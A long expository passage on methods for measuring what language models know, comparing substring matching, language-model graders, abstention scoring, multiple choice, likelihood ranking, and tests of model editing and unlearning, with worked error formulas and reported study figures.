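Let p be the share of answers that are really right. The marking misses a share m of the right answers and gives credit to a share f of the wrong ones. The right answers then contribute p(1 - m) to the score, and the wrong ones contribute (1 - p)f, so

measured accuracy = p(1 - m) + (1 - p)f

Two hypothetical models each answer 40% of the questions correctly. Model A gives short answers with unusual names, so substring matching misses 15% of its right answers and credits 5% of its wrong ones. Model B writes long answers that mention several candidates, so substring matching misses 5% of its right answers and credits 20% of its wrong ones.

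| | True accuracy | m | f | From right answers | From wrong answers | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 15% | 5% | 34% | 3% | 37% |
| Model B | 40% | 5% | 20% | 38% | 12% | 50% |

The table shows a 13-point gap between two models with equal knowledge. A tester could easily produce a gap like this by giving each model a different prompt or by comparing a wordy model with a terse one.

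Even when m and f are the same for every model, the error depends on the model's true accuracy, p. With m = 10% and f = 5%, a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 13.5%, while one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 73%. The weaker model gains because most of its answers are wrong and can be marked correct, while the stronger model loses because most of its answers are right and can be missed. The errors cancel when p = f / (m + f), which is one third in this example.

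If the error rates are the same for every model, the scores keep the models in the correct order as long as m + f is below 1, but the gaps between them shrink. The true gap of 70 points becomes 59.5 points, which is 70 multiplied by (1 - m - f). If the error rates differ between models, the order can reverse. If model A's true accuracy were 50% instead of 40%, it would score 45%, still behind model B.

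### Correcting a score with a hand-marked sample

If the tester knows m and f, solving the equation for p gives the true accuracy:

p = (measured accuracy - f) / (1 - m - f)

When m = 0 and f is the chance rate, this is the correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests. In both cases, a known share of the answers that deserve no credit receives it anyway.

In practice the tester has to estimate the errors by reading some answers. An efficient method is to sample separately from the answers that the program marked right and those it marked wrong. Let a be the share of the first group that a person judges right, and b the share of the second group. Then

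p = measured accuracy × a + (1 - measured accuracy) × b

For model B, the program marks half of the answers right. Of every 50 credited answers, 38 are truly right, so a is 76%. Of the 50 rejected answers, 2 are right, so b is 4%. The corrected accuracy is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 4% = 40%.

A real sample gives only estimates of a and b. If the tester reads 100 answers from each group, the standard error of model B's corrected accuracy is about 2.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 45%. This interval is wide but excludes the uncorrected figure of 50%. Each model needs its own sample, because a and b depend on how that model writes. The method also assumes that the people marking the sample are right, so they may need to look things up as well as compare each answer with the reference.

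### What checks of substring matching have found

The size of these errors depends heavily on the answers. Fastowski and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the substring-matching result every time. They had told the models to reply in one to three words, and the models mostly did. For example, when asked where Judi Dench was born, a model wrote either "York" or another city, such as "Birmingham". The researchers found no negated answers and no valid aliases missing from the references.

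Finding no errors in the 200 audited answers makes an overall error rate above 1.5% unlikely for answers like these, but doesn't rule out a lower one. If the program mismarked 1.5% of answers, a sample of 200 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. The audit is weak evidence about answers with full sentences or reasoning, because the instruction to be brief removed most opportunities for the program to mark a wrong answer correct.

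Fan and colleagues checked how much their results depended on reverse matching, which accepts answers that merely occur inside the reference. They rescored answers to 35,821 questions from three benchmarks without reverse matching. The answers came from the original Llama-3.2-3B, a version trained with FSPO, and a version trained with their own method, CorVer, which rewards sentences whose names often occur together in Wikipedia.

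| Version | Two-way matching | One-way matching | Answers accepted only in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.68% | 36.20% | 457 |
| FSPO | 40.60% | 39.36% | 432 |
| CorVer | 45.98% | 45.67% | 132 |

The order stayed the same, but CorVer's lead over the original grew from 8.3 points to about 9.5. The original model relied on reverse matches more than three times as often as CorVer. A marking rule can therefore affect the scores of versions of the same model differently, even when the prompts are identical. Some of the 457 answers may have been acceptable short forms, such as a surname, and others mere fragments, so these results don't show how many deserved credit.

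To check the answers by meaning, Fan and colleagues had a language model, GLM, mark all three versions' answers to 300 of the questions. GLM accepted 44.00% of the original model's answers, 47.33% of FSPO's and 54.33% of CorVer's, compared with 42.00%, 47.00% and 52.33% under two-way matching. The increases amount to six, one and six answers.

These small differences suggest that the substring totals were about right and slightly too low. They don't show that the individual marks were right, because false credit and missed credit cancel out in a total. If the matching had missed 16 answers and wrongly credited 10, the total would differ by the same six. The comparison also relies on another model's judgement, which can be wrong.

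The two checks support using substring matching when answers are short and factual, the alias lists are good, and the model separates its final answer from its reasoning. Neither check covered the conditions in which matching is most likely to fail, such as long answers, heavily inflected languages and questions with several valid answers.

### Language-model graders

A language-model grader is a second model that checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. It usually receives the question, the reference answer, the tested model's response and marking instructions. It can recognise "Москве" as Moscow, treat "not Paris" as a rejection of Paris, and accept an unlisted alias.

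Many decisions in the grader's instructions affect the score. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), the grader also receives a passage of context. For questions with one answer, it checks whether the response has the same meaning as the reference. For questions with several valid answers, it also checks the response against the passage. It replies "yes" if the response contains a factual mistake and "no" if it is correct, so a program that interpreted "yes" as "correct" would reverse the results.

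If a model names the right author but adds the wrong year of publication, a grader that follows that wording literally marks the answer wrong because it contains a factual mistake, whereas substring matching would give credit for the author. An answer of "I don't know" contains no mistake but isn't correct either, so neither mark clearly fits.

Without a reference answer, a grader has to rely on its own knowledge. Fan and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because the grader and the tested model probably learned from similar texts and may lack the same facts. They show three false claims that GPT-4o-mini accepted, including one that gave the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779. A grader given the reference answer 11779 can reject 11777 by comparing the two, without any knowledge of Ronkonkoma.

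Even then, graders can reason badly. Chirkova and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B to explain why the answer naming Cristiano Ronaldo in Latin letters had failed the substring test. Both gave extra information in the answer as the cause, which is impossible because adding text around a substring doesn't remove it. The models were explaining a failure rather than marking an answer, but the result shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a grader has understood the marking rule.

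Accuracy also depends on which model does the grading. Chirkova and colleagues tested how well models could judge whether two explanations of an error meant the same thing. On 50 examples, strong commercial models agreed with a human 85 to 90% of the time, while Solar, a smaller open model, agreed 60%. Deciding whether "NYC" matches "New York City" is much easier, so these figures don't carry over directly to short factual answers.

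Gekhman and colleagues provide a more relevant check. They asked models for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A language model compared the answers with the reference. They chose these relations partly because each has a single answer at a clear level of detail, unlike birthplaces. Their appendix reports a human evaluation of the grader and gives figures for exact match alongside:

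| Relation | Grader: precision | Grader: recall | Exact match: precision | Exact match: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 96.39% | 100% | 100% | 19.52% |
| Author | 94.04% | 100% | 100% | 35.01% |
| Manufacturer | 90.76% | 100% | 100% | 18.56% |
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.58% |

Precision here is the share of credited answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that were credited, which equals 1 - m. Exact match never credited a wrong answer, but it missed between 60 and 81% of the right ones. The grader missed no right answers and credited a few wrong ones.

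Overall accuracy hides the difference between the two methods because nearly all the sampled answers were wrong. The grader was right on at least 99.76% of the answers for every relation, and exact match on at least 98.11%. But only about 1 to 2.3% of the answers were right, so a program that rejected everything would be about 98 to 99% accurate. That share can be calculated by dividing exact match's error rate by its miss rate, since exact match gave no false credit and all its errors were missed right answers.

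For manufacturers, the grader marked only about 0.24% of the wrong answers as right, but because so few answers were actually right, these errors made up 9% of all the answers it marked right. A grader that performs very well on ordinary benchmark answers can therefore be less reliable when a study draws hundreds of samples to find a single correct one.

Exact match can still be better than a grader for some purposes. Gekhman and colleagues used it to collect training examples in which the model's answer was certainly right. Missing most of the right answers did no harm, because they had more questions than they needed. They also avoided running the grader on the whole set. Grading can take a lot of compute, since 1,000 answers to each of 1,700 questions makes 1.7 million answers per model.

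### SimpleQA and the mark for not answering

Substring matching gives "I don't know" the same mark as a false answer, but graders can distinguish the two. The best-known example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, difficult factual questions that OpenAI released in late 2024. Its grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The third mark makes it possible to report two accuracies. One divides the correct answers by all the questions, and the other divides them by the questions that the model attempted. A common summary is the harmonic mean of the two, also called F1. Fan and colleagues cite figures for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after KnowRL, a training method that rewards declining to answer when the model is unsure. The share correct in this table follows from the other two marks:

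| SimpleQA result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.34% | 2.00% |
| Incorrect | 76.33% | 60.33% |
| Not attempted | 21.33% | 37.67% |
| Correct among attempted | 2.97% | 3.21% |
| F1 | 2.61% | 2.46% |

After training, the model gave far fewer false answers, which most users would welcome, but its accuracy and F1 both fell slightly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted barely changed. So the model declined to answer more often, but it was not much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

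How often a model should decline to answer depends on the scoring rule. If declining and answering wrongly both score zero, the model should always guess. In Fan and colleagues' version of KnowRL, a right answer scored 2 points, declining scored 1 and a wrong answer lost 1. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is 2q - (1 - q), which exceeds the 1 point for declining only if q is above two thirds. Under that rule, Qwen3-4B eventually declined 26,868 of 40,964 questions. Its accuracy afterwards averaged only 19% across five benchmarks, but this is a poor measure of what it knows, because it may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined.

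Fan and colleagues detect refusals by comparing the whole answer with three set phrases, such as "I don't know". This misses "I'm not certain", which isn't on the list. The omission doesn't affect the score when refusals and errors both get zero, but it would distort a separate count of questions not attempted. A hedged guess such as "I don't know, perhaps York" is harder to classify. Substring matching marks it correct if York is the right answer, whereas a grader needs instructions on whether such a guess counts as an attempt.

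When a reference answer is wrong, both substring matching and graders reject correct answers and accept those that repeat the mistake. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are incorrect, and replaces the set with 1,000 filtered and revised questions and an improved grader prompt. If 3% of the references in a test were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score about 97% even with a perfect grader.

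On a benchmark as hard as SimpleQA, small amounts of false credit matter most for weak models. Fan and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters before any extra training, marking answers by two-way matching instead of SimpleQA's own grader. The models scored between 2.01% and 5.69%, with Llama-3.2-3B at 2.24%. If the matching had credited just 1% of Llama's wrong answers and missed none of its right ones, the model's true accuracy would be 1.25%, little more than half the reported figure. The same error rate would lower its score on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, only from 57.8% to 57.4%. Missed credit would change the TriviaQA score by more percentage points. If the matching had missed 10% of the right answers and given no false credit, Llama's true score would be 2.5% on SimpleQA and about 64% on TriviaQA.

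## The same questions scored by different methods

When a tester scores one fact by both candidate ranking and free generation, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model writes the right answer | The model doesn't write it |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer ranks first | Known on both tests | Known by ranking only |
| The right answer ranks lower | Known by generation only | Known on neither test |

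Ranking can count a fact as known merely because the candidate set leaves out a wrong answer that the model would score higher, or because the model guessed correctly from a short list. In free generation, the model may write something true but vague, or decline to answer. Greedy decoding may also choose a first token that leads to a wrong answer, and the marking program may reject a right answer because of its form.

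The opposite mismatch has other causes. The scoring rule may favour a distractor, as length normalisation does when a wrong name has a predictable ending. The candidate set may list the right entity under a name the model rarely uses. The marking program may mark a wrong answer as correct. A model that writes out its reasoning may also reach an answer it ranked low before it started reasoning.

If r is the share of facts known by ranking only and g the share known by generation only, then

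ranking accuracy - generation accuracy = r - g

Two methods can therefore have the same accuracy and still disagree on many facts. For example, if r and g are both 20%, the accuracies are equal but the methods disagree on 40% of the facts.

*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, compares free answers with displayed multiple choice, in which the prompt prints the options and the model picks one. Models got 21% of cases right in both formats, 15% wrong in both, 19% right only in multiple choice, and 6% right only in free answers. In the other 39% or so, the free answers earned partial credit. Excluding those cases, accuracy was about 66% in multiple choice and 44% in free answers, and results differed between formats in 41% of cases.

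The 6% includes a question that asked for a summary. All five models answered it correctly without options, but four picked a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the list. These questions test comprehension of audio, so the percentages may not apply to recall of facts, but the results show that listed options can mislead a model as well as help it.

### Which method predicts a correct free answer?

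Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of methods in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They asked how well each method reproduces the true marks for a model's free answers. They first tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers by rule and the set also exists in a multiple-choice version.

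They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which allows for agreement by chance:

π = (P_o - P_e) / (1 - P_e)

P_o is the share of questions on which two methods give the same mark. P_e is the share on which they would agree if their marks were random. If q is the share of "right" marks across both methods, P_e = q² + (1 - q)². When half of the marks are "right", P_e is 0.5, so two methods that agree on 75% of questions have a pi of 0.5. Pi is 1 when the methods agree on every question and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

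| Method | Agreement with the true marks (pi) |
|---|---|
| Free answer, DeepSeek v3 grades with the reference | 0.98 |
| Free answer, 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 grades with the reference | 0.97 |
| Free answer, DeepSeek v3 grades without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option singly | 0.43 |
| Displayed multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Candidate ranking | 0.07 |

A small grader given the reference answer did far better than a 671-billion-parameter grader without it. Comparing two answers is usually easier than solving the problem.

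When the model judged the options one at a time, it had to accept the right one and reject every wrong one. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% for graded free answers. But the two methods gave the same mark on only a little over 70% of the questions (pi = 0.43). The accuracies were close because disagreements in the two directions nearly cancelled out. They didn't cancel out when the model saw all the options together, because 85% of the disagreements with the free-answer marks were then questions that it got right only in multiple choice.

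A model's candidate-ranking result on a MATH problem was almost unrelated to whether it could solve the problem. MATH problems need several steps of working, but ranking scores each answer straight after the question, with no room for those steps. Chandak and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the low figure of 0.07. Naming the capital of Uganda takes no working, so that figure is a poor guide to how ranking performs on such facts.

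The comparison also favours the graders, because the true marks describe the model's free answer and the grader reads that same answer. Multiple choice and ranking each draw a new response from the model. A low pi therefore means that a method poorly predicts what the model will write. If a model has stored a fact but fails to write it, the comparison would mark a ranking test wrong for detecting that fact.

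Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions with answers in words, taken from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Four leading models answered without seeing the options. Human annotators compared the answers with the references, using web searches and calculators, and spent an average of more than a minute on each. The analysis kept 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer.

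Several graders that were given the reference answer agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Graders without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were wrong answers it accepted. Multiple choice with the options displayed and judging each option separately both agreed even less with the human marks.

The filtering limits this result. It removed more than half of the original questions, many of which make sense only with the answer options, and left a set with a larger share of science and mathematics. The remaining questions, like those in MATH, test reasoning as well as recall.

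### What printed options give away

To see how much the options reveal, Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

| Test | Chance rate | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (a larger set modelled on GPQA) | 10% | 34% |
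| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned version of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU's four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones. The additions lowered the score expected from guessing but made the right option easier to spot by its style. GoldenSwag's questions were selected to reduce such problems, but the trained model scored higher on them than the 87% it scored on the original HellaSwag.

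These scores show that the options contain clues, but not that models normally use them. The trained model was trained on thousands of right and wrong options from the same source. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options, or 14% after correcting for guessing. A model that also sees the question may rely on its knowledge instead.

Models also use the options in a more obvious way. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. The models usually solve the problem first, and if their answer isn't on the list, they try again or work through the options one by one. In free generation, there is no list to show that the first answer was wrong, so that answer would have been final.

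*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) varied when the answer options appeared. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance if the models reasoned only before they saw the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-text level.

Candidate ranking avoids some of these problems if the prompt leaves out the options. The model then scores each answer without the others in the prompt, so it can't eliminate options or pick the odd one out. An answer can still score higher because it reads more naturally, as when the other endings in HellaSwag are strange.

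The order of the options can also affect a model's score. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and picks option A for the rest. It scores 62.5% if the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, 100% if they are all in position A, and 50% if they are all in position D. Spreading the right answers evenly, or averaging over several orders, keeps a preference for A from inflating the total, but the preference can still override weak knowledge on single questions.

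*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* argues for ranking partly because the order and phrasing of options can affect which one a model chooses when it generates an answer. But ranking removes the effect of order only if the options aren't in the prompt.

### Letters, full answers and unreadable replies

Even with the options in the prompt, the tester has to decide how to read the model's choice. This became widely known in 2023 through a dispute over why Meta's LLaMA models scored lower on MMLU on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The results differed because three common programs scored the test differently. The original MMLU program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's HELM gave credit only if the right letter was the model's most probable next token out of the whole vocabulary. The leaderboard used a program from the research group EleutherAI,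 which at the time compared the probabilities of the full answers.

A model may give the correct letter, C, more probability than the other letters but still be more likely to begin its reply with "The", so it passes the original test and fails HELM's. If full answers are compared, their length and wording affect the score again. Comparing only letters requires the model to link each letter to its option, which weak models may do badly.

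If the model writes its reply, a program has to find the chosen letter in the text, and sometimes it can't. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), which tests English and Swahili grammar and spelling, the program could read 103 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to the English questions, and 95 of them were right. It could read 97 replies from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and 52 were right. A language model then read the remaining replies. All 34 of Claude's were right, but only 15 of Qwen's 40 were. Including these replies widened the gap between the two models from about 39 percentage points to 45.

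The benchmark contains both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, but it can't show how the format affects a score. The multiple-choice questions test contrasts between forms and the short-answer questions test whether a model can produce a form, so no question appears in both formats, and Lelièvre and colleagues report only the combined accuracy. A model that guesses blindly gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right and almost none of the short-answer questions.

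### Score levels and the order of models

Removing the answer options lowers most scores. On the filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, Chandak and colleagues found a drop of over 20% across models, and the best of the 17 models scored 60% without options. A model that could answer 60% of four-option questions unaided and guessed blindly on the rest would score 70% in multiple choice. So if the drop is in percentage points, guessing explains at most about half of it for the best model, and the options must have helped in other ways.

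*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots the same questions about the day's news with and without five answer options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Without the options, accuracy fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. The chatbots could search for news, so part of this difference reflects the quality of their searches rather than what they remember.

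The drop may be much smaller for simple recall. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the formats on five models and found multiple-choice scores 9.2 points higher on 50 MMLU questions. On ten factual recall questions about AI, the difference was only one point, but ten questions are far too few to show that the format doesn't matter for facts.

Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed significantly when they had to answer freely instead of choosing from options, because some lost more points than others. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably. On GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune the models that rose for conversation, while developers of open models care more about multiple-choice scores.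 They didn't test that explanation, but they did have a different model grade the answers, and the ranking hardly changed.

Ranking can also disagree with multiple choice that shows the options in the prompt, even when both use the same questions and answers. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each question and its possible answers into plain statements and ranked the statements by likelihood, much as LAMA's successors, such as BEAR, do. Across ten multiple-choice datasets and 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, the results diverged systematically from prompted answers. They point out that likelihood scoring usually still puts the question and options in the prompt, which makes it closer to prompting than to ranking bare statements. The text given to the model before scoring may therefore matter as much as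 whether the tester reads probabilities or generated text.

In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on four models. The methods were free generation, scoring the option texts, scoring the option labels, having the model rate each option, and comparing the numerical representations of prompt and option. No method was best for every model. Scoring labels worked best for three of them, but for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct both free generation and scoring the texts did better. The questions were about irony, humour and other indirect language, so the results are weak evidence about factual recall. But researchers in both fields face the same temptation to choose the most flattering method after seeing the results, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to their analysis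 in advance.

### A date that changes the ranking but not the answer

The choice of method can also affect whether a change to the prompt or the model appears to work. The clearest evidence comes from the conflict cases of Hossain and colleagues, in which a former office-holder ranked above the successor until the researchers put a short date, such as "In 2022:", before the question. They recorded both the ranking and what the models wrote.

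| Model | Successor ranks first, with date | Model writes successor, with date | Model writes successor, without date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78% | 15% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 15% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 1% | 5% |

The researchers chose only cases in which the former holder ranked first without the date, so the successor ranks first in 0% of them. They also chose cases in which a longer phrase with a date reversed the order, so a shorter phrase was likely to reverse it in many of them too. The ranking column therefore overstates how much a date would help on ordinary questions.

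The date greatly improved all four models' results when they were scored by ranking. In free generation it clearly helped only Mistral, which went from no successors to 11 in 71 answers. Llama went from about four in 87 answers to one. The comparison isn't exact, because the two columns for written answers cover 32 to 87 cases per model, while the ranking percentages match those for the full sets of 101 to 596 cases. But this mismatch can't plausibly explain differences as large as 81% against 1%.

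Most of the written answers named neither person. The models were base models, which continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions. They often wrote sentences like "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President", which is true but doesn't name anyone. When the prompt included the date, answers like this made up 15 to 79% of the total, depending on the model, and other answers named a third person.

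Vague continuations don't explain the whole difference between the two methods. Among the answers that named one of the two office-holders, Qwen-2.5-7B named the successor in about eight of 12 without the date and six of 16 with it. These numbers are too small to be sure that the date moved the written answers towards the former holder, but they show no sign of the large improvement in favour of the successor found by ranking.

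Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the successor's name in 21% of cases in which that name had lost the ranking. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to greedy decoding not being restricted to the two candidates, but that can't be the whole reason, because extra rivals don't help a name that has already lost to one. Other differences between the methods may also contribute. The ranking uses length-normalised scores, which can reverse the order of two names. It also scores each name directly after the question, while a model that writes freely may first restate the question ("The head coach of FC Shakhtar Donetsk is") and give the name in that new context. And the marking program accepts aliases, whereas the ranking uses one name per person.

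The same normalisation weakens the evidence that the models knew the newer fact. A successor's name counted as recoverable if its average log probability was at least -3 per token, or about 5% per token, when the prompt included a date. A three-token name at that threshold has a total probability of 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, so a name can pass the filter even though the model would almost never write it.

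Hossain and colleagues also edited the models' internal states directly, by adding a fixed set of numbers meant to shift them towards newer facts. In the held-out cases, this put the successor first in 32 to 54% of rankings. But no model wrote the successor's name more often than it did with the plain prompt, and Llama returned an empty answer 72% of the time. Ranking alone would have shown an improvement in Llama even though it had mostly stopped answering. Hossain and colleagues keep ranking as their main measure because they want to know whether an internal change shifts a preference, and ranking is reasonable for that narrower purpose.

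The two methods can also give similar results. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. They measured whether each model followed the statement or its memory, once by searching the written answer for either city and once by comparing the two cities' log-likelihoods. They report a high correlation between the two measures. One likely reason is that the prompt names one of the candidates and clearly asks for a city, so the models were less likely to write anything else. The wording still had a large effect, as starting the sentence with "Of course" instead of asking a question changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on its memory by 95 points.

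### Edited facts

Model editing changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. Editing methods often score close to 100% on their usual tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct a model's wrong answers, then had the model answer the same questions freely. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate over six methods was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% on the usual tests.

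The usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the program feeds in the right answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts the next one. This differs from candidate ranking because there are no distractors, but the model still doesn't have to write an answer by itself. For example, the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. When the model is asked whom she married, it receives "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola", even if it would have begun with another name. The score is the share of tokens it predicts correctly, so it can get partial credit for a wrong name.

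Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, changing each part of the test separately. This table arranges their results in steps from the usual test to a realistic one, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
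| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model grades the answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides where to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME and FT-M change the model's existing weights, while WISE and GRACE store the new facts in added components. GRACE beat ROME on the usual test but came last on the realistic one. Its score fell sharply when instructions preceded the question, which suggests that it had tied the new answer to the exact wording of the edit.

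For the other three methods, the largest drop came at the last step. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the reference, which hides whatever the model would have written next. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name. Another continued the correct answer "April 1st" into "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

A model that repeats the right name has learned the fact but not when to stop, so marking it wrong underestimates the edit's effect on knowledge. But a model that goes on to contradict itself may have learned only to produce a certain string. The 55.6% for ROME is therefore a fair estimate of how useful the edited model would be to someone asking a question, though the share of facts it stored may be somewhat higher.

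### Removed facts

Unlearning aims to make a model forget certain facts, for instance because they are private or dangerous. Here an insensitive test leads to the opposite error, since a fact that the test fails to find looks as if the model has lost it. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, removed facts about 200 famous people and tested them in several formats. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the right answer, not what it wrote. For Llama-3-8B, two of the methods gave these results:

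| Model | Direct question | Filling a gap | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| After gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% |
| After rejection tuning | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make texts about the person less probable. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with phrases such as "I don't know".

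The gap-filling and multiple-choice questions test the same facts, but gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right answer by 49% on the gap-filling questions and by 20% on the multiple-choice ones. Guessing accounts for some of that difference. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, a model that knew nothing would still give the right one a probability of 25% on average, and the part above 25% fell by 31%, which is still well short of 49%.

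Ye and colleagues argue that the training suppressed particular tokens rather than the fact. If the answer is 1947, the model learns not to write "1947", but in multiple choice it only has to write "A". Alternatively, multiple choice may be easier, so that a weakened memory is enough to pass it. To help separate these explanations, another of their tests asked the direct questions again but had the model spell out its answers character by character, which forces it to use different tokens. Before unlearning, the two versions were about equally hard, at 46.1% and 42.5%. Gradient ascent then lowered the probability by 42% for ordinary answers and only 15% for spelled ones, which a difference in difficulty can't easily explain.

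The result is less clear for Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent cut the spelled answers by 55%, but it also cut them by 42% for facts the model was supposed to keep, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

Rejection tuning shows why a low score on direct questions is weak evidence of forgetting. On Llama, it lowered the probability of right answers to direct questions by 58% for facts it was meant to remove and by 48% for facts it wasn't. On multiple-choice questions, the falls were only 6% and 5%. The model had learned to refuse questions, but the facts were mostly still there. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in claims that models were meant to keep. Unlearning harmed these claims most on gap-filling questions and least on multiple-choice questions.

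*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) recommends multiple choice as a check on whether a model has lost a fact. A model that has merely learned to give other answers should still favour the right option, whereas one that has lost the fact should give all the options about the same probability. But the unlearning method proposed in the same paper trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options, so an even spread shows that the training worked on that format and doesn't show that the model has lost the fact.

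The scoring method can also affect conclusions about unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested whether further training would bring back knowledge that models had lost through unlearning. Accuracy returned to the original model's level when the researchers compared the probabilities of the option letters, but it did not recover to a similar extent when they compared the probabilities of the option texts. The first result suggests that unlearning had only hidden the facts, while the second leaves open the possibility that it had removed them.

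### Facts that seem to vanish after training

Models can also seem to forget facts that nobody tried to remove. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions and tested its general knowledge. On TriviaQA questions, the share of free answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 63.1% to 43.8%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, accuracy barely changed, and the right answer ranked as high as before.

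The contrast was even sharper in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, while its accuracy on the non-medical parts of MMLU rose slightly, from 66.7% to 67.5%. The two tests use different questions, so this is weaker evidence than the matched comparison on Llama. But the model would hardly have kept its MMLU score if it had lost nearly all of its general knowledge.

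Much of the apparent loss came from the scoring method. The medical training examples pair each correct option with an explanation, which may have taught the models to write longer answers, and exact match rejects any answer with extra words. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that Llama had answered correctly before the training and failed afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. A smaller share named the wrong person or thing, as would be expected if the model had forgotten the fact. With four worked examples in the prompt, the trained model again answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

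## When a model recognises an answer that it does not produce

Chen and colleagues conclude that their medically trained models could still recognise facts that they no longer recalled. Other researchers make similar claims about models that nobody has retrained. The argument behind these claims runs as follows:

- The model picks the right answer when a tester supplies it.
- The model doesn't produce that answer when a tester only asks the question.
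- Therefore the model has the knowledge but can't reach it.

A model may pick the right answer from a set of candidates and fail to produce it in free generation, but this does not prove that it has knowledge it cannot produce. It may have picked the answer by ruling out the others or by guessing, and it may have failed to produce it because the prompt was badly chosen. The conclusion is justified only if stored knowledge is the best explanation for the choice and the failure persists under other reasonable prompts.

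### Likelihoods, direct questions and hidden states

Testers measure recognition in several ways, which differ in how much they can reveal beyond free generation.

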